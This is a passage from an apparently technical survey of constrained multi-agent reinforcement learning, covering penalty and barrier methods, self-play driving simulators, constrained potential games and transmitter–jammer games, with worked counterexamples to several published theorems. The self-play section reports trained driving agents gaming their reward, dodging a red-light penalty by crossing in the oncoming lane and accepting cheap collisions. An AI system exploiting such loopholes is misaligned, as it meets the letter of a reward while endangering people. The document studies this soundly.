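$$\eta\,x \;\text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad \eta\,\alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) \;\text{ for } x<0,$$

with fixed $\eta$ and $\alpha$. Above the limit this is an ordinary price. Below the limit it becomes a small bonus for being safer than necessary, which levels off so that the cars don't stop moving altogether.

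Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the penalty gives the same solution as the limit whenever $\eta$ is at least as large as the right multiplier. This no longer holds when the bonus is added. For the delivery robot with two routes, the right multiplier was 6. With $\eta = 7$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot would take the short route on 22 per cent of trips instead of the permitted 30 and earn 5.3 instead of 5.8. With $\eta = 5$, it would always take the short route, exceeding the limit. So a fixed $\eta$ makes a car too cautious if it is set too high, and lets the car break the rule and accept the penalty if it is set too low.

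In MetaDrive, the cars trained for 2,000 episodes and earned about as much total reward as two existing methods, one of which ignores costs. The paper's main text reports no crash rates for this experiment and describes reward as its primary objective, so the result provides little evidence about safety.

#### Self-play with penalties

Self-play became famous through zero-sum games such as chess and Go, but *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes driving as probably general-sum. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues still trained good drivers through self-play alone, without human examples, over 1.6 billion km in their simulator Gigaflow. Their cars drove for an average of 17.5 simulated years between incidents.

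That corresponds to more than 3 million km, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). Human drivers in the United States cover about 800,000 km per police-reported crash. But Gigaflow's cars shared simulated roads with copies of themselves, and *TerraZero* (2026), a newer self-play project, points out that those roads were all synthetic.

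Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they want to use the cars. Their reward follows Gigaflow's. A car gains 0.25 for each waypoint on its route, loses up to 1 for crossing the stop line at a red light, and loses $C(1+0.1v)$ for a collision at speed $v$. Each car draws its own $C$ between 0 and 1, which is meant to produce a mix of more and less cautious drivers. In terms of the multiplier method, each car has a fixed multiplier on harm, and no car has a limit on the harm it causes.

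Some violations are worthwhile despite the penalties. A car with $C = 0.1$ loses only 0.2 for a collision at 10 m/s, less than it earns at the next waypoint. Pairs in which both cars had a $C$ below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one car had a $C$ below 0.1. How careful the other car was made little difference, so even very cautious cars are penalised for collisions with careless ones.

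For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set all the penalties to their maximum. Some cars still avoided the red-light penalty by driving past the stop line in the oncoming lane, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers watched. In most of the others, the light had changed after the car crossed the line, which is a violation in the test simulator but not in the training simulator. Gigaflow's cars hardly ever ran a red light on the same benchmark, although their penalty was apparently very similar.

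To test giving way, the researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them, even though it had priority. Hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. Nothing in their reward referred to the line, and any consistent rule for who goes first works when all the cars use the same policy.

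Self-play works less well with people, who expect the car on the side road to wait. At pedestrian crossings, the cars stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39 per cent of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking, the cars drove across in front of them 15 per cent of the time. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a model of human driving to the reward.

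In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9 per cent of tests in simulated traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 16.8 per cent, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8 per cent. Training on more maps helped most, as cars trained on 50,000 maps without human data caused a collision in only 3.8 per cent of tests.

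Sisask and colleagues suggest adding more of the traffic code to the reward, such as a penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red. They have not found a general way to decide whether a car has yielded at a give-way line. The right-of-way definitions in RSS could be part of such a test, because they specify which of two cars must brake and when it must start.

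## Network users who share capacity limits

Users of a data network usually have no priority rules like those that settle which driver brakes when two cars meet. Each user wants a short delay for its own traffic, but the links have limited capacity. The users therefore have separate rewards under a shared limit, like the drivers at the junction with one risk limit for both. Learning is hard in such games in general, and most existing guarantees cover constrained Markov potential games, a class that Alatur and colleagues introduced.

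### A quantity that every selfish change improves

Three users each send data over one of two links. On the fast link, each user's delay is 10 ms times the number of users on it. On the slow link, the delay is always 25 ms. Each user cares only about its own delay.

If the users join their links one at a time, we can add up the delay each one faces on arrival. With all three on the fast link, this sum is 10 + 20 + 30 = 60.

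| Users on the fast link | Delay on the fast link | Sum of delays on arrival | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 2 | 20 | 55 | 65 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | none | 75 | 75 |

If all three are on the fast link, one of them can save 5 ms by moving to the slow link, and the sum falls by 5. If all three are on the slow link, one can save 15 ms by moving, and the sum falls by 15. The match is exact for every move by a single user. With rewards in place of delays, a potential function $\Phi$ gives each joint policy a number. Whenever one agent $i$ changes its policy and the others keep theirs, the change in its reward must equal the change in the potential:

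$$\Delta J_i = \Delta \Phi.$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is minus the sum in the table.

A game with a potential resembles a team, because an agent that changes its policy alone to improve its own reward also raises a function common to all agents. In a team, that function is the common reward. Alatur and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest potential among feasible policies is a constrained Nash equilibrium, since an agent that could still gain within the limit would raise the potential. But the potential differs from the users' total reward. It is highest with two users on the fast link, while total delay is lowest with one.

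The class excludes conflicts in which one agent chases another. Suppose an eavesdropper earns 1 when it is on the same link as a certain user and loses 1 otherwise, and the user's reward is the opposite. The user moves away, the eavesdropper follows, the user moves back, and the eavesdropper follows again. Each move raises the mover's reward by 2, so a potential would have to rise by 8 over the four moves, but it would also have to return to its starting value because both agents are back where they began.

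Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, show that every game with finitely many states and actions has a function that tracks individual gains up to some error $\alpha$. When the agents follow the policy that maximises this function, none can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing its own policy. For the eavesdropper, $\alpha$ is at least 2, which is as much as any move can gain, so the guarantee is trivial. The guarantee is useful for games that nearly have a potential, and Das and Eksin extend it to games with constraints in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*.

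Now suppose that the fast link may carry at most one user on average. If user $i$ picks it with probability $p_i$, the limit is $p_1+p_2+p_3 \le 1$. When the sum equals 1, each user would still save at least 5 ms by using the fast link more, but cannot do so without breaking the limit. Every choice of probabilities that sums to 1 is therefore a constrained Nash equilibrium, as with the farms that share a well.

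### Taking turns

If two users notice that the fast link is free and move to it at the same time, they break its capacity limit. The coordinate ascent algorithm of Alatur and colleagues therefore changes one agent's policy at a time.

1. The agents start with a feasible joint policy.
2. Each agent works out the best policy for itself within the shared limit, assuming that the others keep their current policies.
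3. The agent with the largest improvement adopts its new policy, and the others keep their old ones.
4. The agents repeat this until nobody can improve by more than $\varepsilon/2$.

In step 2, each agent faces a single-agent problem with a limit, so the multiplier method can solve it without a duality gap. Each agent solves its problem to within $\varepsilon/2$, so no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ at the end.

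The number of rounds is limited because the potential is bounded. Suppose there are $n$ agents, a run lasts $H$ steps, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Any joint policy can be turned into any other by replacing one agent's policy at a time. Each replacement changes that agent's total reward, and therefore the potential, by at most $H$, so the potentials of any two joint policies differ by at most $nH$. Every round before the last raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$, so the algorithm stops within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. For 10 agents, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 400 rounds, each with 10 single-agent problems.

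A feasible starting point can be hard to find unless there is only one limit. In that case, the agents can briefly cooperate to minimise the cost. They need no shared signal for this because the minimisation problem is unconstrained.

The solver in step 2 must never exceed the limit, even slightly. Suppose user 1 always takes the fast link, and a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 lets user 2 take it 1 per cent of the time. The total is then 1.01, which exceeds the limit of 1. User 3 cannot bring the total back within the limit, and users 1 and 2 could do so only by increasing their own delays. The algorithm therefore finds no improvement for any user and stops at a policy that breaks the limit and is not an equilibrium.

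### How much data the agents need

Agents that do not know how the network responds to their actions must learn this from samples. Alatur and colleagues give two bounds on the number of samples needed in games with a single limit. If a simulator can show the result of any action in any state, the number grows no faster than $H^8/(\varepsilon^3\zeta^2)$, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of agents, states and actions. If the agents can learn only by acting, and must stay within the limit as they learn, the bound grows as $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^5c^2)$. Halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32. They leave open whether safe exploration needs that much data.

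The constant $\zeta$ comes from the strong form of the Slater condition. With $d$ for the limit,

$$\zeta = \min_i\, \min_{\pi_{-i}}\, \max_{\pi_i}\, \big[\,d - J_c(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\,\big],$$

and the bounds require it to be positive. Each agent must be able to bring the cost below the limit by at least $\zeta$, whatever the others do. The conveyor belts meet this condition with $\zeta = 1/2$. The three network users do not. If two of them always use the fast link, the cost is already 2, and the third cannot lower it. The bounds therefore suit limits on joint events that any one agent can prevent, such as both drivers entering a junction, but not an ordinary limit on total capacity.

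Safe exploration also requires each agent to have slack of at least $c$ whenever the others' policies are feasible. Coordinate ascent can itself remove this slack. Once user 1 has taken the whole allowance, user 2's only feasible policy is to stay on the slow link.

### An experiment with eight agents

Alatur and colleagues tested coordinate ascent on a game in which eight agents each choose one of four actions, twice in a row. They call it a congestion game, although an action's reward increases with the number of agents who choose it. One action, D, gives the highest reward. Rewards are also much higher in the system's safe state than in its unsafe state. If more than four agents choose the same action in the safe state, the system becomes unsafe.

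The starting state is unsafe half the time. If more than four agents choose the same action there at the first step, the cost is 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5. Over 50 runs, the agents reached a point where none could gain, with a cost close to the limit. Those that started in the unsafe state split equally between D and the second-best action, although they would all have preferred D without the limit.

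The test provides little evidence about safety, though. As the paper describes it, a cost can arise only in the half of runs that start in the unsafe state, so the expected cost could never exceed 0.5 whatever the agents did. Alatur and colleagues also acknowledge, in a footnote to the published 2024 version, that a game like this may not be a Markov potential game, even though each state on its own has a potential.

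### Learning at the same time

Coordinate ascent needs a coordinator to organise the agents' turns and compare their improvements, and rival companies may not accept one. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) lets all agents learn at once. Each agent sees the state, its own action and reward, and the shared cost, but not the other agents' actions or rewards.

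The method replaces the hard problem with a series of easier ones. In each, the agents look for a joint policy that has a higher potential, is close to the current one and meets a slightly stricter limit. The method applies a penalty for moving away from the current policy to both the potential and the cost, which makes the easier problem convex, so it has a single solution. The agents approach that solution in small steps. Each agent adjusts its policy to raise its own reward while the measured cost is within the stricter limit, and to lower the cost when it is too high. The agents all see the same cost, so they can switch between the two kinds of step together without sending messages.

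With exact information, the method finds an $\epsilon$-approximate constrained equilibrium in on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps. With samples, it needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-7}$ of them, so halving the error takes up to 128 times as much data. The method requires a starting policy strictly within the limit. It also requires a uniform Slater condition, which means the agents can always create some room under the limit by changing their policies together slightly. Unlike the condition for coordinate ascent, this one holds for the three network users, because whoever is using the fast link can use it a little less.

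The agents are slightly less independent than the title suggests. They all have to run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues call a possible form of implicit coordination. The analysis also requires them to pick the same intermediate policy at random after each easier problem, so they need a shared random number. Agents with different limits on the same cost can all adopt the strictest one if they can tell each other their limits. The method does not cover agents with different costs.

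Jordan and colleagues tested the method on two simulated games with two, four and eight agents. In an energy market, small producers decided how much to supply, with their expected total limited to 16. In a pollution game, factories chose clean production for a profit of 2 or dirty production for 4. If any factory chose dirty production, all of them paid a tax of 4 in the next round. The limit in this game capped the number of clean choices to guarantee a minimum output. The learners converged in both games and met the limits on average or approximately.

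However, the pollution game does not fit the paper's definition of a potential game if factories can react to pollution. Suppose two factories always produce cleanly.

| Change | Effect on that factory's reward |
|---|---|
| A decides to produce dirtily whenever there is pollution | none, since there is no pollution |
| B changes to dirty production | some amount $g$ |
| A returns to clean production | a loss of 2 for each polluted round |
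| B returns to clean production | $-g$ |

Both factories are back where they started, but the effects add up to a loss, so no single function can represent them. The proof does not apply to this game, though its convergence in the simulation is encouraging.

### A barrier that rises near the limit

The policies that Jordan and colleagues' method tries on the way to an equilibrium may exceed the limit. Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid this with a logarithmic barrier. If $c(x)$ is the shared cost of the joint choice $x$, each agent $i$ adds the same term to its own reward $u_i$:

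$$B_i(x) = u_i(x) + \eta \log\big(d - c(x)\big).$$

The logarithm falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit $d$. For small changes, the barrier acts like a penalty of $\eta/(d-c(x))$ per unit of cost. This penalty depends only on the current gap between the cost and the limit, whereas a multiplier has to be learned from past violations.

With $\eta = 0.15$, the three users of the fast link face a price of 1.5 ms when their total use is 0.9 and 15 ms when it is 0.99. The most any user could save by switching from the slow link to the fast one is 15 ms, so nobody wants to push total use past 0.99, even though the limit is still 0.01 away.

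The barrier also solves the problem of simultaneous moves. Because all the agents add the same term, the modified game has a potential equal to $\Phi$ plus the barrier. When each agent takes a small step in the direction that most improves its own $B_i$, the steps together form a single step that increases this potential, even though the agents exchange no messages.

A step that is too long could still jump over the barrier. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023), which uses the same barrier for a single agent, describes the choice of step size as the main challenge. With $m$ agents, Jordan and Kamgarpour use

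$$\gamma = \min\Big\{\frac{d-c(x)}{2mL^2},\; \frac{1}{M(x)}\Big\},$$

where $L$ limits how fast rewards and costs can change, and $M(x)$ limits how sharply the modified potential can bend near $x$. Both terms shrink as the agents approach the limit. The proof shows that at least half of the remaining room is left after every joint step. Each agent can calculate $\gamma$ alone, provided it knows the number of agents, the bounds and the current cost.

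Because its steps are short, the method can take on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ rounds to reach an $\epsilon$-approximate constrained equilibrium, compared with $\epsilon^{-2}$ for similar games without a shared limit. Some round is guaranteed to produce such an equilibrium, but it may not be the last round. The agents must also start strictly within the limit and know exactly how their own reward and the shared cost respond to small changes. With noisy estimates, a step could overshoot, and Jordan and Kamgarpour leave that case and games with changing states to future work.

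The method was tested on a network with five links and five users. Each user has a fixed path and chooses how much data to send along it, between 0 and 10. Its reward is 42 per unit sent, minus a congestion cost for each link on its path. That cost rises with the link's total load. Two links have capacity limits, of 2.7 and 7. All users started by sending 0.5 and learned at the same time. They converged to a constrained equilibrium, and both limited links stayed within capacity in every round.

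In this game, every user of a link has the link's full congestion penalty deducted from their reward. The potential is the users' combined earnings minus each link's penalty counted once, whereas the sum of their rewards subtracts the penalty once per user, so three times for a link with three users. The point with the highest potential therefore generally has more traffic than would be best for the users as a group.

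### A return to multipliers

These methods avoid the ordinary multiplier because of the duality gap that Alatur and colleagues found. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) uses the multiplier again. In each round, its algorithm penalizes all agents for the shared cost with the same multiplier, uses an existing method to find an approximate equilibrium of the resulting unconstrained game, and then adjusts the multiplier. The final policy is drawn at random from those of all the rounds. The agents do not need a feasible starting policy, which would be an advantage.

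The paper states a theorem that the duality gap is zero under the strong Slater condition. The example with two conveyor belts meets that condition but has a gap of 0.41. Whether this contradicts the theorem depends on which policies the priced problem allows.

| Policies allowed in the priced problem | Best feasible reward | Priced value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent and within the limit | 3.09 | 3.09 | 0 |
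| all independent | 3.09 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| all correlated | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The printed definition matches the top row, since it maximises only over "permissible" policies, meaning those that meet the limit. The theorem is then true but trivial, because no permissible policy exceeds the limit, so a price of zero is always best and the priced problem is the same as the original. The algorithm needs the middle row, because it solves a game in which agents may exceed the limit and are charged for doing so, and in that case the theorem is false.

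The proof in the appendix assumes that the possible distributions of states and actions form a convex set, which holds for correlated policies. The proof follows *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022), where the goal is to find correlated policies. But Feng and colleagues define a Nash equilibrium as a policy in which the agents act independently, so they cannot use the bottom row either.

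The problem affects safety as well as the theorem. Suppose that in each round the algorithm finds the belts' equilibrium with the highest penalised reward. As the price moves back and forth around 1, both belts run fast in about half the rounds and slowly in the rest. A random draw from these rounds exceeds the limit by 0.5 about half the time, so the expected violation stays at about 0.25 however long training lasts. Feng and colleagues' bound implies that it should shrink towards zero. Their proof derives an inequality for one fixed multiplier, in which safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. It then changes the multiplier from round to round to count only the unsafe rounds, which the inequality does not permit.

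On the belts, the algorithm would reach a safe equilibrium if the method inside it returned "always slow" every time, but the theorem does not require the method to do so.

Even a duality gap of zero would not guarantee an equilibrium. Alatur and colleagues keep the belts' reward at 4 when both run fast and change it to 3 otherwise. The gap is then zero, and with a Lagrange multiplier of 1 all policies tie, including the one where each belt runs fast half the time. That policy is within the limit, but it is not an equilibrium, because either belt could raise the reward from 3.25 to 3.5 by always running fast.

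Feng and colleagues check the strong Slater condition without relying on duality. For each agent, they set up a zero-sum game without limits in which that agent minimises the cost and all the others together maximise it. Efficient algorithms exist for such games. If every agent can keep the cost below the limit, the condition holds, and the smallest margin can serve as the constant $\zeta$ in coordinate ascent.

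### Who ends up on the fast link

A constrained equilibrium can be poor or unfair, and the agents' starting point often determines which equilibrium they reach. If all three users start on the slow link, each could save 15 ms by switching to the fast one. Coordinate ascent breaks the tie arbitrarily, and the user it picks keeps the fast link permanently.

With the barrier, users who start with equal probabilities keep them equal. But if one user starts with a slightly higher probability and the users keep learning, the gap grows, as it did for the drivers with equal multipliers, until that user has nearly the whole allowance.

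| Outcome | Delays of the three users (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | 20, 20, 25 | 65 |
| coordinate ascent from the slow link | 10, 25, 25 | 60 |
| barrier, equal start | about 22 each | about 67 |
| barrier, one user slightly ahead | about 10, 25, 25 | about 60 |
| taking turns on the fast link | 20 each on average | 60 |

The equal division under the barrier is the slowest overall, because users who choose at random sometimes pick the fast link together and sometimes leave it empty. A rota would give all three users an average of 20 ms and would need only a shared clock. Policies that depend on the time step can represent a rota, but nothing in coordinate ascent favours finding one. If all users start on the slow link, the first to update takes the fast link at every time step.

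## Radio transmitters and jammers with private power limits

Network users share the capacity of a link, but a battery-powered radio has its own power limit. For example, a transmitter might have enough battery to send a message in at most 60 per cent of time slots. A rival's jammer might have enough to fill at most 30 per cent of slots with noise, which destroys any message in them. The transmitter's reward is the share of slots in which a message gets through, and the jammer's reward is minus that share, so the game is zero-sum.

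If the transmitter sends with probability $p$ and the jammer independently jams with probability $q$, a message gets through in a fraction $p(1-q)$ of slots. The transmitter gains by sending more often unless the jammer jams every slot, and the jammer gains by jamming more often unless the transmitter is silent. Both therefore use their whole allowance, and a message gets through in $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42$ per cent of slots. Raising the jamming limit to 50 per cent reduces this to 30 per cent. In both cases, using the whole allowance is the only equilibrium, and unlike at the junction, it doesn't matter who commits first. Neither radio can push the other over its limit, because each controls its own power use.

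Each radio also has to be unpredictable. If the transmitter always sent in the first six of every ten slots, a jammer that noticed the pattern would jam three of those six.

| Jamming limit | Both choose at random | Jammer can predict the transmitter | Transmitter can predict the jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% of slots carry a message | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 50% |

The conveyor belts did best with a coin that both controllers could see. Here, each radio needs a coin that the other can't see.

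### A limit that depends on the rival

Suppose the transmitter also reports on a remote pump, and a safety rule requires a message to get through in at least 35 per cent of slots. The jammer's behaviour then affects whether the transmitter meets its own limit. The transmitter can get a message through in 42 per cent of slots against a jammer with a 30 per cent allowance, but in only 30 per cent of slots against one with a 50 per cent allowance. The jammer with the larger allowance can therefore leave the transmitter with no feasible policy.

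The second game has no constrained Nash equilibrium. The transmitter can meet its minimum only if the jammer jams at most 41.7 per cent of slots, but the jammer would then gain by jamming more. If the jammer also had to let the transmitter meet its minimum, it would stop at 41.7 per cent and the game would have an equilibrium. Real jammers have no such obligation, but a regulator could impose one on two licensed networks that interfere with each other.

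Existence theorems usually exclude such cases by assuming the strong Slater condition. For individual limits, this condition requires each agent to have one policy that keeps its cost below its limit by some margin $\zeta$, whatever the others do.

The two power limits satisfy this condition, because a silent radio uses no power. The minimum on messages does not, even with the 30 per cent jammer, because the condition covers every policy of the rival, including those that break the rival's own limit. If the jammer jammed every slot, no message would get through. That game still has an equilibrium, at 42 per cent, which shows that the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. A modeller can often make the condition hold by building the limit into the rival's set of choices. If the jammer can only choose $q$ between 0 and 0.3, the transmitter can exceed its minimum by 7 percentage points.

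### Why a feasible reply is not enough

Besides a feasible reply, Debreu's theorem needs feasible replies that change continuously, and this is where the margin $\zeta$ matters.

A variant of this game keeps the two power limits but replaces the minimum with a limit $d$ on $pq$, the share of slots in which the jammer destroys a message. It also changes the rewards, so that the transmitter earns 1 for every message it sends, while the jammer earns 1 for every message it destroys and loses 0.5 for every slot it jams. The jammer's expected reward is $(p-0.5)\,q$, so it jams as much as it can when $p$ is above 0.5 and not at all when $p$ is below 0.5.

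With $d = 0.1$, the only equilibrium is $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$. With $d = 0.01$, it is $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.02$. With $d = 0$, there is no equilibrium. If the jammer is silent, the transmitter sends in 60 per cent of slots, which makes jamming worthwhile. Once the jammer starts, the transmitter has to stop sending, and then the jammer stops.

The transmitter can always meet the limit by staying silent. But at $d = 0$ silence meets it only with equality, and the transmitter's best reply drops from 0.6 to 0 as soon as the jammer jams at all. *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* notes that, in general, the continuity used in the existence proof can fail without the strong Slater condition, even with a single agent.

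### Equilibria when the situation changes

The radios so far face the same situation in every slot. Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz extended the theory to games with changing states in 2000, in what Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, describe as the first study of constrained games of this kind. Altman and Shwartz assumed finitely many states and actions, and gave each agent its own limits. An earlier paper by the same pair, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, outlines the proof:

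1. Describe each agent's behaviour by how often each combination of state and action occurs, as in the proof of zero duality gap for one agent.
2. Hold the other agents' policies fixed. The remaining agent then has an ordinary constrained problem, and a linear program gives its best feasible replies.
3. Map every combination of behaviours to the agents' best replies. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination is a best reply to itself, and this is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

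Dynamic programming, the usual method for games without constraints, works backwards from the value of each state. It generally fails here because the limit applies to total power across all states, so whether a radio should transmit now depends on how much of its allowance it will need in other states.

Altman and Shwartz let all agents control one common state, and each agent sees that state and everyone's past actions. Rival radios seldom have this much information about each other. In *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, each agent has its own state, which only it can affect or see, and the coupled costs are long-run averages. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if the strong Slater condition holds and each agent's state keeps changing so that its starting point has no lasting effect.

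Suppose the transmitter's channel is good in half of all slots, when a message carries 2 units of data, and bad in the other half, when it carries 1. Let $z_g$ and $z_b$ be the shares of all slots in which the transmitter sends over a good and a bad channel. Against a jammer that jams 30 per cent of slots at random, its linear program is

$$\max\; 0.7\,(2z_g + z_b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_g + z_b \le 0.6,\quad 0 \le z_g \le 0.5,\quad 0 \le z_b \le 0.5.$$

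The solution is $z_g = 0.5$ and $z_b = 0.1$. Dividing each frequency by how often its state occurs gives the transmitter's policy, which is to send in every good slot and in 20 per cent of bad slots. This policy delivers 0.77 units per slot. If the transmitter's actions also affected its next state, for instance by draining a battery, the program would need an equation for each state requiring the transmitter to enter it as often as it leaves.

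The jammer in this model cannot see the channel, so it can do no better than jam at random. If it could see the channel, and the transmitter kept the same policy, it would jam only good slots and cut the data to 0.5 units per slot. The model therefore also forbids policies that react to the costs an agent actually incurs, since these costs would reveal something about the rival. This is a strong assumption for radio, where a transmitter often learns from acknowledgements which messages arrived.

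The main wireless application is power control among phones that send to the same base station. Using more power gives a phone a clearer signal but causes more interference for the others. The paper refers to work by Huang, Malhamé and Caines, who found approximate equilibria for large populations of such users but did not establish that an exact one exists.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau extended the existence results to much more general state spaces, which can include continuous quantities such as battery charge. Their 2021 proof requires rewards and transition probabilities to be sums of separate contributions from each agent. They dropped that requirement in 2023 but kept a Slater condition.

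### When direct opposition becomes hard to solve

Zero-sum games are normally among the easiest to solve, because each agent can look for the policy whose worst outcome is best. That advantage disappears when each agent has its own limit on something both affect, a case that Jordan and Kamgarpour report as intractable. An example with two rival networks shows how.

The networks advertise speeds $s$ and $t$. The first earns $s - t$ and the second earns $t - s$, so their rewards always add up to zero. By law, neither may advertise more than the average speed it delivers. These speeds, $u_1(x,y)$ and $u_2(x,y)$, depend on the networks' choices of radio channels, $x$ and $y$:

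$$s \le u_1(x,y), \qquad t \le u_2(x,y).$$

The first network has no control over $t$. It can improve its reward only by advertising a higher speed, so it must choose channels that maximize $u_1$. The second network does the same for $u_2$. Solving this zero-sum game therefore means finding a Nash equilibrium for the objectives $u_1$ and $u_2$. These could be any two functions, so the networks could have any mixture of common and conflicting interests.

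In general, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that a solution always exists but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Either network always has a feasible reply, because it can advertise less, so a lack of feasible replies doesn't cause the difficulty.

The example only works if the limits are individual. If the first network changes channels and this slows the second, the second has to correct its advertisements. Under shared limits, the first network could not make that change. The game then stays tractable if the feasible region is convex.

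Individual limits avoid this problem when each depends only on its own agent's behaviour, as with the two batteries. Zero-sum games with extra constraints are also tractable when only one agent's actions affect the next state. Altman, Sarkar and Solan reduce them to a linear program in *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*. An example would be a transmitter that drains its battery while facing a jammer on mains power, as long as the jammer's noise affects only the current slot.

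### Learning with a common signal

General-sum games without these special features need a less demanding goal. Chen and colleagues (2022) use correlated equilibrium, in which agents act on recommendations from a common signal, as the drivers did with the traffic light. Each agent has its own limits, and the costs may depend on all the agents. Their motivating examples include a jammer with a limit on average power and a radio network in which each user has a limit on average delay.

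Chen and colleagues let an agent randomise its response to a recommendation, whereas Boufous and colleagues considered only fixed replacements of one action by another. Suppose the game lasts a single slot and the signal always recommends silence to the jammer. The only fixed replacement is to jam for certain, which breaks the 30 per cent limit, so a test with fixed replacements would accept a jammer that never jams. With random replacements, the jammer can jam with probability 0.3, so the recommendation fails the test. Chen and colleagues prove that fixed replacements are enough in games without constraints.

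A common signal doesn't change the result for the two radios. The transmitter can ignore the signal and send at random in 60 per cent of slots, which guarantees that at least 42 per cent of all slots carry a message. The jammer can also ignore the signal and keep that share from exceeding 42 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also prove a zero duality gap, under a version of the strong Slater condition. Their result is compatible with the gap for the conveyor belts because it concerns one agent at a time. The joint policy stays fixed while a single agent looks for the best way to modify its own actions. A third modification can produce any blend of two others, so the set of possible outcomes is convex.

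Their algorithm works in rounds like the later one by Feng and colleagues, and also ends with a random draw from all the rounds. But every agent has a multiplier for each of its own limits, and each round looks for a correlated equilibrium. With a standard algorithm called V-learning for the inner step, the number of samples grows as

$$\frac{H^9 S A^2}{\epsilon^4},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the largest number of actions any agent has and $\epsilon$ the permitted error. The number of joint actions does not appear, so the method avoids the exponential growth that limited central shields. Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples, compared with 4 times for V-learning without limits.

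The paper is somewhat unclear about whose limits must be met when an agent changes its policy. Its definition of equilibrium considers only changes that keep the joint policy "feasible", which it defines as meeting the limits of all agents, but its optimisation problem and algorithm check only the limits of the agent that makes the change. The two readings are equivalent for the battery limits, but for the minimum on messages they differ on whether the jammer has to limit its jamming.

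### Prices that go round in circles

The two radios also reveal a problem with the guarantee. Let $\lambda$ be the price of sending in a slot and $\mu$ the price of jamming one. Sending instead of staying silent then gains the transmitter $1 - q - \lambda$, and jamming gains the jammer $p - \mu$. When both prices are between 0 and 1, the priced game has exactly one equilibrium, with or without a common signal:

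$$p = \mu, \qquad q = 1 - \lambda.$$

Each radio's behaviour depends on the Lagrange multiplier for the *other* radio's power limit. At $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\mu = 0.6$, both radios use exactly their allowance. If the transmitter sends too often, its multiplier rises, and in the new equilibrium the jammer jams less while the transmitter sends as often as before. The jammer is then below its limit, so its multiplier falls. The transmitter sends less only after this, and the correction overshoots.

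With small step sizes and Lagrange multipliers that start at zero, the multipliers eventually circle the correct values at a distance of about 0.3. The transmitter's probability of sending swings between 0.3 and 0.9, and the jammer's probability of jamming swings between 0 and 0.6. The averages over a full circle are correct, with the transmitter sending in 60 per cent of slots, the jammer jamming in 30 per cent, and a message getting through in 42 per cent.

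But a policy drawn at random from the rounds exceeds the transmitter's limit about half the time, and its expected violation stays near 0.1 however long training lasts. Chen and colleagues state in their theorem that this violation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Like Feng and colleagues' bound, the theorem cannot be right as printed, because cautious rounds offset excessive ones only in the average. The delivery robot, which alternates between its two routes, is a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' theorem with just one agent.

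### One limit on two opponents

Generalised Lagrangian policy optimisation, a 2023 method for zero-sum games, handles a limit on an expected total that both agents affect. Each agent has its own state, as in the wireless model, but the effect of its actions on that state is unknown in advance. The rewards can vary arbitrarily between episodes. The method represents both agents by their state-action frequencies, adjusts these in opposite directions and uses a multiplier for the limit. After $T$ episodes, the total shortfall in performance and the total violation are each at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so their averages per episode are at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

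When two opponents share a power limit, their game can have equilibria with different values, whereas all equilibria of an ordinary zero-sum game have the same value. Suppose a regulator replaces the two power limits with one cap, $p + q \le 0.9$. The pair $(0.6, 0.3)$ is still a constrained Nash equilibrium, but so are $(0.9, 0)$, where 90 per cent of slots carry a message, and $(0, 0.9)$, where none do. The result depends on which radio uses the allowance first.

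### Solutions that keep changing

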